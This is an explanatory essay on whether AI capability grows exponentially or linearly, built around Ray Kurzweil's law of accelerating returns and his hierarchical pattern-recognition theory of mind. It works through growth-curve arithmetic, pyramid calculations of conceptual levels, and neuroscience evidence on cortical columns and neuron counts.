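# Is AI progress exponential or level by level? Kurzweil's hierarchy argument and the growth of machine intelligence

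## What it means for AI progress to be exponential

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, and the computing power that developers put into them has grown by a large factor each year. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the growth of intelligence. On one view, intelligence also grows exponentially, with each system's capability doubling that of its predecessor at regular intervals. On the other, each improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the last, so resources that multiply every year produce only steady, equal improvements.

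The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who pictures intelligence as a hierarchy of levels, concludes that growth is exponential. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, came close to the rival view of intelligence in *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that a system's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He still expects enormous consequences, because he thinks the value of intelligence rises much faster than intelligence does. Someone can therefore deny that intelligence grows exponentially and still forecast a decade of explosive change, which suggests that "AI progress" refers to more than one thing.

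### Inputs, capability and effects

Most of the systems in question are *models*, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During *training*, the program repeatedly makes predictions, typically of the next word in a text. A formula scores how wrong each prediction was, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that score, which is called the *loss*. *Compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Researchers test what a finished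 model can do on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule.

Compute is an *input*, as are money, researchers, data and better methods. *Capability* is what a model can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. *Effects* are what happens in the world as a result, such as work done, drugs found, revenue and damage. The research institute Epoch AI divides its work in much the same way. Its *Making sense of AI* puts hardware, investment and data centres under inputs, tests of models under "progress", and forecasts of AI's effects on the world under impacts.

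Growth figures for AI's inputs do not by themselves show how fast its capability grows, though the two are easily confused. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil applies the word "exponential" to the power of information technologies, by which he means price-performance, capacity, and bandwidth. For AI, those are inputs. The publisher's blurb for one of his books mentions the prospect of "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold", which is a claim about capability. Inferring the growth of intelligence from the growth of hardware requires a premise about how intelligence depends on hardware.

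*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts that premise into one line:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is capability, C is compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how efficiently current methods use compute. If a new method needs 100 units of compute to reach a performance that used to take 300, A has tripled, which has the same effect as tripling C. The product A × C is called *effective compute*. The paper assumes only that F is differentiable, which roughly means that its curve has no jumps or sharp corners. Much of the argument over exponential AI progress is about the shape of F.

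Another function, with its own shape, links capability to effects. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of the economy, models these links separately. One part derives AI development from compute, another covers which work AI can automate, and a third calculates economic growth and investment. The third part also affects the inputs, since profits from current systems can pay for future compute.

### The shapes of growth

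*Linear growth* adds the same amount every period. The formula is y = a + b·t, where t is time, a is the starting value and b is the gain per period. With a = 10 and b = 10, the series runs 10, 20, 30, 40, 50.

*Exponential growth* multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period: y = a·gᵗ. With a = 10 and g = 2, it runs 10, 20, 40, 80, 160. Exponential growth can be slow, as with savings at 1 per cent interest, which take about 70 years to double. Growth can also speed up without being exponential. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by more each time, but the factor from one to the next keeps falling (4, then 2.25, then about 1.8). In *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, the computer scientist Victor Lagerkvist complains about the loose use of "exponential" for fast or accelerating growth. Lagerkvist grants that science moves in surges rather than along a straight line,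 but points out that many other functions would fit surges just as well.

A *power law*, y = c·xᵖ, usually relates an output to an input rather than to a date. Multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. With c = 1 and p = ½, inputs of 1, 4, 16 and 64 give outputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so each doubling of the output takes four times the input. With p = 1/10, each doubling takes 1,024 times the input.

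*Logistic growth* starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. Its formula is y = L / (1 + α·e⁻ᵏᵗ), where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, e is about 2.718, and α sets the starting value. If a quantity starts at 1, nearly doubles each year at first and has a ceiling of 100, its yearly values, rounded to whole numbers, are 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. The yearly gain is largest around half the ceiling, at the *inflection point*, and shrinks after that.

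### Logarithmic axes

The *logarithm* of a number is the power to which one must raise a chosen base to get that number. In base 2, the logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Doubling a number adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm, whether the number goes from 1 to 2 or from 512 to 1,024.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on an ordinary axis, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, because taking logarithms of y = a·gᵗ gives log y = log a + t·log g, and the slope of the line gives the growth rate. Linear growth curves and becomes less steep, because going from 20 to 40 takes twice as long as going from 10 to 20 but covers the same height on the chart. Logistic growth follows a straight line for a while and then flattens.

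Kurzweil also remarks that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". On ordinary axes, the knee where the curve seems to take off suddenly depends on how the chart is drawn. Extending the chart by ten years moves the knee ten years to the right.

The meaning of a straight line also depends on which axes are logarithmic. If both are, a straight line is a power law with slope p. If only the horizontal axis is, a straight line means that capability rises by equal amounts each time the input is multiplied by the same factor. On such a chart, test scores can rise steadily with compute even though each centimetre to the right may take ten times as much compute as the one before it.

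### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The trouble with logistic growth is that nobody can recognise it early on. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why from the equation that generates the curve:

rate of growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

The bracket slows growth as y approaches the ceiling L. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the equation reduces to approximately "rate = k × y", which is pure exponential growth. Early measurements therefore provide a lot of information about k but almost none about L.

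The table compares a pure exponential with two logistic curves. All three start at 1 and double, or very nearly double, in the first year.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
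| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After six years the quantity has grown about sixtyfold, and the curve with the low ceiling is only 6 per cent below the exponential. Measurements with an error of 10 per cent could not distinguish the two curves. Eight years later, the exponential is more than seventeen times as high as the curve with the low ceiling.

Better measurement doesn't always help us find the ceiling of an S-curve. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling. Even with infinitely many perfect data points from below that level, we couldn't tell where the ceiling is. Something similar can happen when a technology spreads. The early data come only from enthusiasts, and if the majority behaves differently, we can't use those data to predict how many people will eventually adopt the technology.

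Fitting an S-curve anyway tends to place the inflection point too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to it as cases came in. The estimated turning point kept moving later with the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Forecasts of "peak oil" have a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert put the peak of world production between 1985 and 2000. Oil is finite, so production must have some ceiling, but later forecasts repeatedly announced an imminent peak while production kept rising.

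A good fit to unfinished growth, whether exponential or logistic, is weak evidence about whether a ceiling is near. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) considers a plateau in AI plausible but acknowledges that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. A firmer forecast needs an account of what drives the growth and what would stop it.

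### One history, two readings

Suppose the input to AI doubles every year for ten years, from 1 unit to 1,024, and capability depends only on this input. Capability is proportional to the input on the first reading and is the base-2 logarithm of the input on the second.

| Year | Input | Capability if proportional | Capability if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
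| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 6 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 7 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 8 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |

Both capability columns use the same input. Proportional capability grows exponentially and gains 512 in the last year, as much as it had reached in all the time before. Logarithmic capability grows linearly, by 1 point a year, even though the step from 0 to 1 takes 1 extra unit of input and the step from 9 to 10 takes 512. Twenty years of doubling would increase the input a millionfold, which would raise capability a millionfold on the proportional reading and by 20 points on the logarithmic one. Which reading is right depends partly on what scale suits intelligence, and we cannot work that out from the arithmetic.

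The readings also diverge if the input grows more slowly. If it doubles every two years instead of every year, then after ten years proportional capability is 32 instead of 1,024, and logarithmic capability is 5 instead of 10. The logarithmic line is half as steep but still straight. It flattens out only if the input's growth falls well short of exponential.

Between these readings lies the power law, which people often overlook in the debate. If capability is the square root of the input, it goes from 1 to 32 over the decade and doubles every two years, which is still exponential growth, only slower. The square root and the logarithm both have diminishing returns, but when the input grows exponentially, the square root also grows exponentially while the logarithm grows linearly. Diminishing returns to compute are therefore not enough to show that progress is linear.

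Whether growth is exponential depends on the variable it is measured against. On the proportional reading, capability grows exponentially with time but only linearly with the input. Lagerkvist argues that if improvements in language models were exponential, adding a single new text to the training data would make a model significantly better, which is absurd. His argument works against growth that is exponential in the amount of text, and only if each text multiplies capability by a factor well above 1. It does not apply to the claim that capability multiplies from year to year while the data multiply as well.

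The example can be extended to economic value, which is the basis for Altman's optimism. If each extra point of capability in the logarithmic column triples the system's economic value, then after ten years the value has grown 59,049-fold and the input 1,024-fold. The spending looks worthwhile even though capability has grown only linearly. If each point multiplies value by 1.5 instead, the value grows only about 58-fold, far less than the input. Altman gives no figure for this factor. He calls the value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential", meaning that the factor itself rises with each step, and he gives this as the reason to expect exponentially rising investment to continue.

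### What "level" can mean

The points from 0 to 10 in the logarithmic column are only marks on a scale. People in the debate also talk about "levels" of intelligence, and the word "level" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

In Kurzweil's account, a level is a layer of patterns that combine patterns from the layer below, as letters combine strokes and words combine letters. We call this a *conceptual level*, and it is part of a mind's internal organisation.

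An *ability threshold* is the point in size, compute or loss at which a model goes from failing a particular task to solving it, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. A *paradigm* is a general method of building AI systems, and new ones appear as the field develops. One paradigm is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Another is reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a model works through problems step by step and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ge and colleagues model AI progress in terms of paradigms, multiplying one S-curve for the base model by another for reasoning.

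Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. A model might cross the threshold for three-digit multiplication by making fewer errors per digit, without a new layer of concepts. A new paradigm can make many tasks possible at once without changing the number of parameters. Even if neuroscientists proved that the brain stacks its concepts in layers, that would not establish how much compute the next layer requires, and the argument for linear progress depends on that figure.

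## Kurzweil's account of intelligence as a hierarchy of levels

Kurzweil bases his case on two theories. One is that computing power grows exponentially. The other is that the brain thinks by recognising patterns, then patterns made of those patterns, and so on through many levels. A reader can combine them to argue that intelligence grows only linearly, the opposite of Kurzweil's conclusion.

### The law of accelerating returns

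Kurzweil calls his theory about technology the *law of accelerating returns*. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that information technologies get exponentially cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers shorten the work on their successors.

The essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) turns this into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

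V = c₁ × W

rate of growth of W = c₂ × V

Substituting the first into the second gives W a rate of growth of c₁c₂ × W, so W grows exponentially, and V with it. Kurzweil then adds that cheaper computing attracts more spending. If spending also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps going up, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, W would grow with the square of time and V would grow linearly. Kurzweil considers proportionality a cautious choice, because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design each multiply computing power by some factor.

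The historical record is better support than the model. Kurzweil's main chart shows how many calculations per second a constant dollar bought from 1939, when the German engineer Konrad Zuse was building computers out of relays, to 2023. The line stays roughly straight on a logarithmic axis through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in the collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he put the total gain at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months. For recent years he gives a doubling time of about 16 months and a gain of 11,200-fold since 2005, and the two figures are consistent.

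Kurzweil's claim of double exponential growth has held up less well. In 2001 he reported that the doubling time had fallen from three years in the early twentieth century to two years and then to one. The doubling time is now sixteen months, so on his own figures the trend has continued but the doubling time has stopped falling.

Kurzweil counts better algorithms as another exponential, which multiplies the gains from hardware. In MIT's *Ray Kurzweil*, a recorded guest lecture for a course on artificial general intelligence, he cites a government study of 23 engineering problems. Over a decade, he says, hardware had improved about a thousandfold and algorithms by an average of roughly 26,000-fold. He also reproduces a 2010 report in which the US president's science advisers found that, in many areas, better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors. One of their examples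 is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988. Improvement on a fixed problem like that is easy to time, but it's much harder to say by what factor a new algorithm improves a system's thinking.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls brain-scale hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he writes that the organisation of computing resources matters at least as much as their capacity. He looks to the brain for a model of that organisation.

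### The pattern recognition theory of mind

The *neocortex* is the thin outer layer of the mammalian brain. In humans it makes up about 80 per cent of the brain and, spread flat, would be about the size of a table napkin. Different regions handle vision, faces and language. Many neuroscientists infer that the regions work in different ways, but Kurzweil thinks they all run the same algorithm. He builds on the work of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who examined tissue from many regions and found the same repeating structure in all of them.

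According to Kurzweil's *pattern recognition theory of mind*, the repeating unit is a module of about 100 neurons. Humans have about 300 million of these modules, or about 30 billion neurons. Each module learns to recognise one simple pattern, usually a sequence, and passes its output to other modules as part of their input, so a module for a word can take its input from modules for letters. The hierarchy consists entirely of these connections, and a module for an abstract idea sits in the same thin sheet as a module for the edge of a shape.

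In *How to Make a Mind*, an excerpt from his book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) says the mind's basic operation is to represent a pattern of several elements with one symbol, then use that symbol as an element in a larger pattern. His evidence includes everyday observations, such as that people recite the alphabet as a string of short sequences and can't recite it backwards unless they learn that as a new sequence. This fits his theory, but also many others in which memory stores lists in chunks.

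Conceptual levels extend well beyond words. Kurzweil's example of a high-level task is reading *A Tale of Two Cities* and naming its main themes. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, might have managed this if it had found documents that discussed the themes, but Kurzweil judged that it could not work them out from the novel alone.

Kurzweil argues that a hierarchy has to grow from the bottom up. He writes that a system "will only learn about two—preferably one—hierarchical levels at a time", because each level needs a fairly stable one underneath. He would start a digital neocortex with networks that had already learned to recognise speech, print and the structures of language. It would then reread the same documents, gaining a new conceptual level each time, much as people come to understand a difficult text by rereading it.

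The limit of one level per reading applies to each round of study, not to each year, so progress over time need not be linear. Kurzweil expects digital systems to learn thousands or millions of times faster than people and to copy what they learn to one another without delay. If the time needed for a round of study halved every year, the number of levels gained per year would double every year.

### Twenty per cent more neocortex

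The size of the neocortex matters in this theory because more modules can support more levels. Kurzweil says that about two million years ago our ancestors evolved larger foreheads, which made room for more neocortex. In the MIT lecture, he describes the change as "maybe 20% more neocortex, but it doubled or tripled the number of levels". He explains that the hierarchy is like a pyramid, with fewer modules at each higher level. Primates already had the lower levels they needed, so the new tissue could add levels at the top, where each one takes few modules.

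Kurzweil credits these extra levels with language, art, music and technology. He told *Fortune* that additional quantity "made this qualitative leap possible" (O'Keefe, 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*). The claim is very hard to check because in the lecture he doesn't say how many levels there were before or after the expansion, or how to count them.

Kurzweil expects the same thing to happen again on a larger scale. The skull has no room for many more than 300 million modules, but a neocortex connected to computers in the cloud could use billions or trillions. In the *Playboy* interview (Hochman, 2016), he imagines having three seconds to think of something clever as his boss approaches, and borrowing a billion extra modules for two of those seconds. He also predicts that people will use the extra capacity to "add additional levels of abstraction", and that the results are as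 hard for us to imagine as music would be for other primates.

### The hierarchy argument

The same pyramid can support a much less dramatic forecast. If every level is several times as wide as the one above it, a taller pyramid needs a far broader base. That suggests the following argument:

1. Intelligence consists in conceptual levels, so a mind becomes more intelligent by adding levels.
2. Each added level needs a fixed multiple of the resources that were enough before.
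3. Resources grow exponentially.
4. Therefore the number of levels grows linearly.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. If each level requires b times the resources of the one before, then resources R support log R / log b levels, plus a constant. This number rises linearly when R grows exponentially. For example, if each level takes ten times the resources of the last and resources double every sixteen months, a new level arrives about every four and a half years for as long as the doubling lasts.

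Kurzweil endorses premise 3. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he says computing grows "in" as components get smaller and "out" as people make more chips every year and spend more on them. He accepts that exponential trends eventually end, but he argues in *Responses to contrarianism in AI* that computing needs so little matter and energy that this trend can continue until machine intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than ours.

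Premise 1 is close to Kurzweil's view but stronger than he needs. He explains the difference between humans and other primates by extra levels, but he also recognises ways of being more capable that don't require them. By Kurzweil's account, Watson's command of language was somewhat worse than an educated person's, yet it beat the two best *Jeopardy!* players because it also had perfect recall. A mind with the same number of levels that thought a million times faster would also achieve a great deal more. Inferring linear growth in intelligence from linear growth in levels requires setting such advantages aside and assuming that every level adds the same amount of intelligence.

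Premise 2 is a reader's inference. The image of a pyramid suggests it, but it contradicts Kurzweil's remark, in which 20 per cent more tissue doubles or triples the number of levels.

Kurzweil explains the hierarchy in the MIT lecture, in *How to Make a Mind*, and in the *Fortune* interview, but he never says in any of them that exponential resources bring linear gains in intelligence. He came closest when someone at the MIT lecture asked him which trends were not exponential. He said of information technology, "When it impacts human society it can be linear," and gave the spread of democracy as his example. He did not list intelligence. He brought up the straight-line rise of chess programs' ratings himself, to argue that it is really exponential because the rating scale is logarithmic. Asked why ideas should advance exponentially, he answered that many of them multiply performance instead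 of adding to it.

Kurzweil usually uses "linear" to describe a mistake. He told the Computer History Museum (2013) that people intuitively expect thirty steps to lead to 30, whereas thirty doublings lead to a billion. The hierarchy argument accepts this billionfold growth and concerns how many levels of the hierarchy it will make possible.

### The arithmetic of the pyramid

Kurzweil gives no figure for how quickly the pyramid narrows, so the calculations here are illustrations, not his. In the simplest case, suppose that ten modules feed each module above them and that the pyramid is complete, with a single module at the top. From the top down, the levels contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 modules and so on, and a pyramid with L levels has (10ᴸ − 1)/9 modules in total.

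Nine full levels need about 111 million modules, and ten need 1.11 billion. A brain with 300 million modules can complete nine levels and has 189 million modules left over, but the base of a ten-level pyramid requires a billion. Adding 20 per cent brings the brain to 360 million modules and still leaves it with nine levels. With a thousand times as many modules, it reaches twelve. Doubling the levels to eighteen would take a billion times as many modules as nine levels need.

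The choice of ten is arbitrary, but other values lead to the same pattern:

| Modules feeding each one above | Full levels with 300 million modules | With 20% more | With 1,000 times as many | With 1,000,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 28 | 38 | 48 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

So Kurzweil's claim about the 20 per cent isn't true of a complete pyramid of any plausible width. He must have a different shape in mind, and his remark about putting the new neocortex "at the top" suggests which one.

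Suppose an imaginary ancestor has an unfinished pyramid of 250 million modules in only three levels, with about 225 million at the bottom, 22.5 million in the middle and 2.25 million at the top. If each new level is a tenth the size of the one below it, the next six will have roughly 225,000, 22,500, 2,250, 225, 22 and 2 modules. Together that is about 250,000, or a tenth of 1 per cent of what the ancestor already has. Adding these six levels triples the height of the hierarchy, and 20 per cent more neocortex would supply 200 times the modules needed.

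So Kurzweil's claim is arithmetically possible, provided that our ancestors' hierarchy was still wide at the top. But levels can't be added this way indefinitely. Once the top has narrowed to a module or two, another level needs a broader base, and the arithmetic of the complete pyramid applies again. On this picture, the leap to language needed few new modules because evolution had already built the larger levels below. Whether the next leap would also need few depends on whether the human pyramid still has a wide top, which Kurzweil doesn't say.

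Both calculations also assume that each module feeds only one module above it, which Kurzweil's own examples make doubtful. A module for the letter A is useful in thousands of words, and 26 letters are enough to spell all of them. If higher levels can share the patterns below, the base doesn't have to grow, and a new level needs only enough modules for its own new patterns. If every level took another 50 million modules, 300 billion modules would support 6,000 levels, and the number of levels would grow as fast as the resources. If every level contained ten times as many patterns as the one below, because there are so many more combinations to learn, the number of levels would again grow linearly.

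Kurzweil also wants a digital neocortex to store many redundant copies of common patterns, so that it can recognise them reliably in different forms, but he wants rules to stop low-level patterns from taking up too much memory. To the extent that the base of the pyramid consists of redundant copies, it doesn't need to become ten times as wide for each level added.

These assumptions lead to opposite forecasts from the same theory. In the complete pyramid, exponentially growing resources add levels at a steady pace, and even a millionfold increase adds only six levels to the original nine. In the unfinished pyramid, a modest increase can add several levels at once, as Kurzweil believes it did for our ancestors. If levels share patterns and each new level requires the same amount of resources, the number of levels grows exponentially for as long as resources do. We can't tell which case applies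 from Kurzweil's description of the neocortex, because he doesn't specify the resources each level requires.

### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's forecasts start from an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, not from the number of levels. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every sixteen months, even a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves these dates by only about four and a half years.

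Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He first gave this date in 1999 and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In recent interviews he speaks of reaching artificial general intelligence by 2029, meaning a system that can match any human, not just a typical one, at anything.

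Kurzweil predicts the *Singularity* for 2045, when people who have merged with AI will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change too large to comprehend at our present level of intelligence, and says he doesn't expect growth to become infinite. In 2016 he told Hochman that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. That figure refers to the total output of machines, whereas the millionfold figure refers to the enhancement of human minds.

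*The Singularity is Nearer* describes people as augmenting themselves with "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", and then speaks of expanding intelligence "millions-fold". Kurzweil therefore seems to measure intelligence by the computation behind it, which would make intelligence proportional to computing power by definition. The size of the increase depends on this choice of unit. If intelligence were measured by the number of levels in a complete pyramid, with ten modules feeding each one above, the same enhancement would be a rise from nine levels to fifteen.

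Kurzweil's 2045 date also depends on more than cheaper hardware. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or nearly 27 years at sixteen months each. His old projection was that $1,000 would buy the computation of one brain in 2023. Counting from then, hardware alone would reach a millionfold increase around 2050. Reaching it by 2045 would also require better algorithms or more spending.

Kurzweil expects no sudden jump. In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether AI systems that improve themselves would set off an intelligence explosion and a "hard takeoff", meaning an abrupt and extraordinary acceleration. "No, but it's going to be exponential," Kurzweil replied, according to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*. He added that exponential growth would eventually feel very fast, but he placed himself in the "slow school" of the Singularity. Diamandis also asked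 why the Singularity would take until 2045 if machines match humans by 2029. Kurzweil answered that machines as capable as people would be like having more people. He thinks the Singularity requires humans to merge with AI, which he expects to begin only in the 2030s.

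## Do brains and neural networks support the hierarchy argument?

The argument for linear progress depends on two claims that evidence could overturn. Premise 1 is that minds become more intelligent by adding conceptual levels, and premise 2 is that each new level multiplies the resources needed by a fixed factor. Kurzweil based his account on the brain, so neuroscience is the obvious place to start. Artificial networks are easier to test because researchers can count their layers and switch them off one at a time.

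### One circuit or many

Kurzweil counts resources in modules, which works only if the modules are similar. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes the experiments behind this idea. In the 1950s Mountcastle lowered an electrode into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When the electrode went straight down, nearly all the cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulation at about the same spot on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle concluded that the cells form vertical columns up to half a millimetre wide, and he later called the column an elementary unit of the whole cortex. His co-workers were so wary of the idea that they asked not to be named as authors.

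Kurzweil's module of 100 neurons resembles a narrower structure, the *minicolumn*. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* reports that early researchers found 80 to 120 neurons in cylinders 30 micrometres wide across several cortical areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with about 270. Later work has not supported the idea of a standard minicolumn. In monkeys, for example, one common type of neuron has fairly simple branches in the primary visual cortex and increasingly complex ones in visual areas further forward. A module near the top of the hierarchy may therefore require more resources than one near the bottom.

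Fifty years after Mountcastle discovered the cortical column, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded that it "may have no function". Christof Koch, of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, was harsher in his review of Kurzweil's book for *Science*. In passages reprinted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, he objects that brains consist of hundreds of distinct nerve cell types, each with its own shape, signalling and active genes, rather than identical Lego blocks.

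A weaker version of the idea survives. Some neuroscientists replace the column with a *canonical microcircuit*, a standard wiring diagram without fixed edges. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains that this avoids having to find boundaries between columns, although it is still unclear how far the diagram holds across species. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* supports the repeated circuit but limits its theory to sensory areas, because there is good evidence that the frontal cortex computes differently. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who credits the human leap to added frontal cortex.

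### Is the cortex a hierarchy?

The best evidence that the brain is organized hierarchically comes from vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the cat's visual cortex. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to a bar of light at a particular angle and position. Hubel and Wiesel inferred that each simple cell combines signals from several cells that each respond to a spot of light, with the spots lying in a row. Complex cells responded to a bar at the same angle over a range of positions, and Hubel and Wiesel argued that these combine signals from several simple cells. In this account, each stage combines patterns detected by the one before, much as Kurzweil's theory requires.

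The number of levels is harder to establish. Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed hierarchical processing in the primate cerebral cortex*, arranged 32 visual areas of the macaque's cortex into ten levels. They used 305 known connections, most of which ran in both directions and many of which skipped levels. Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996), in *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*, showed by computer that a huge number of other orderings fitted the connections equally well.

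Kurzweil's theory allows for signals that travel both up and down the hierarchy, since he thinks a word module can send the letter modules below it a prediction of which letter is coming. But the lack of an agreed count of levels is a problem for his argument, because if researchers can't settle how many there are in the best-mapped part of a monkey's brain, they can't check whether the number doubled or tripled in our ancestors.

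Other critics doubt that the theory explains much even if it's true. The psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed the book in *The New Yorker* in 2012, in *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*. He thought only the theory's name was new, since the theory resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and was even closer to a theory by the inventor Jeff Hawkins. Marcus wanted to see a working computer model, and pointed out that machines built on similar lines had often performed poorly. In *Gary Marcus on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), he discussed his own view that the mind is a kluge, or clumsy patchwork. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that pattern recognition is about perception and leaves out imagining, intending and calculating.

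du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, tried to fill some of these gaps. He extended Kurzweil's theory from recognising patterns to producing them, so that it also covers movement, and he implemented the result as a programming language. This is a prototype, though, and a long way from showing that the approach produces general intelligence.

Marcus's complaint about poor performance is outdated in one respect. In the year of his review, a deep network descended from the neocognitron won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and layered networks have dominated AI since. But their success doesn't vindicate all of Kurzweil's account. He thought a hierarchy could learn only one or two levels at a time, whereas the standard training method adjusts every layer of a network at once.

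### Twenty per cent or twice as many

Kurzweil's remark about "maybe 20% more neocortex" is easier to check, because scientists have counted neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped invent a method that dissolves brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei. Researchers then stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, count them in small samples and multiply to estimate the total.

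*The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The review compares three studies, whose averages for the cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion. Kurzweil's figure of 30 billion is well above all three averages.

| Species | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | about 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 billion (estimate) |
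| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion (estimate) |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Macaques and baboon | 1 to 3 billion |

The figures for the other animals come from *The elephant brain in numbers*. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, so the increase is closer to 100 per cent than 20. Most of that growth falls within the period Kurzweil was describing, which began about two million years ago. Our ancestors had separated from the chimpanzee's long before then, but their brains were still not much larger than an ape's.

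Herculano-Houzel's group finds nothing exceptional in how the human brain is put together. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the researchers report that it has the mass, and the split of neurons between cortex and the rest, that one would expect of a primate with so many neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* adds that the cortex's anatomical layers are the same in humans and other great apes, and suggests that evolution increased the number of modules and the number and variety of cortical areas. (Anatomical layers are sheets of cells, six in most of the cortex. They have nothing to do with conceptual levels.)

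The frontal cortex is more disputed. Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution*, found that about 8 per cent of cortical neurons are in the prefrontal region in both humans and other primates. Donahue and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured volume instead and drew the region's border differently. They found that the region's share of the cortex is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees and 1.9 times as large as in macaques. Even if the share never changed, a cortex with twice as many neurons would have twice as many prefrontal neurons, so humans could have gained a great deal of frontal tissue without that region growing faster than the rest of the cortex.

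Doubling the number of modules can't explain the extra levels if the hierarchy is a complete pyramid. It adds one level if each level is twice the size of the one above, and about a third of a level on average if each is ten times the size. Kurzweil's argument still requires the ancestral hierarchy to have been an unfinished pyramid, wide at the top.

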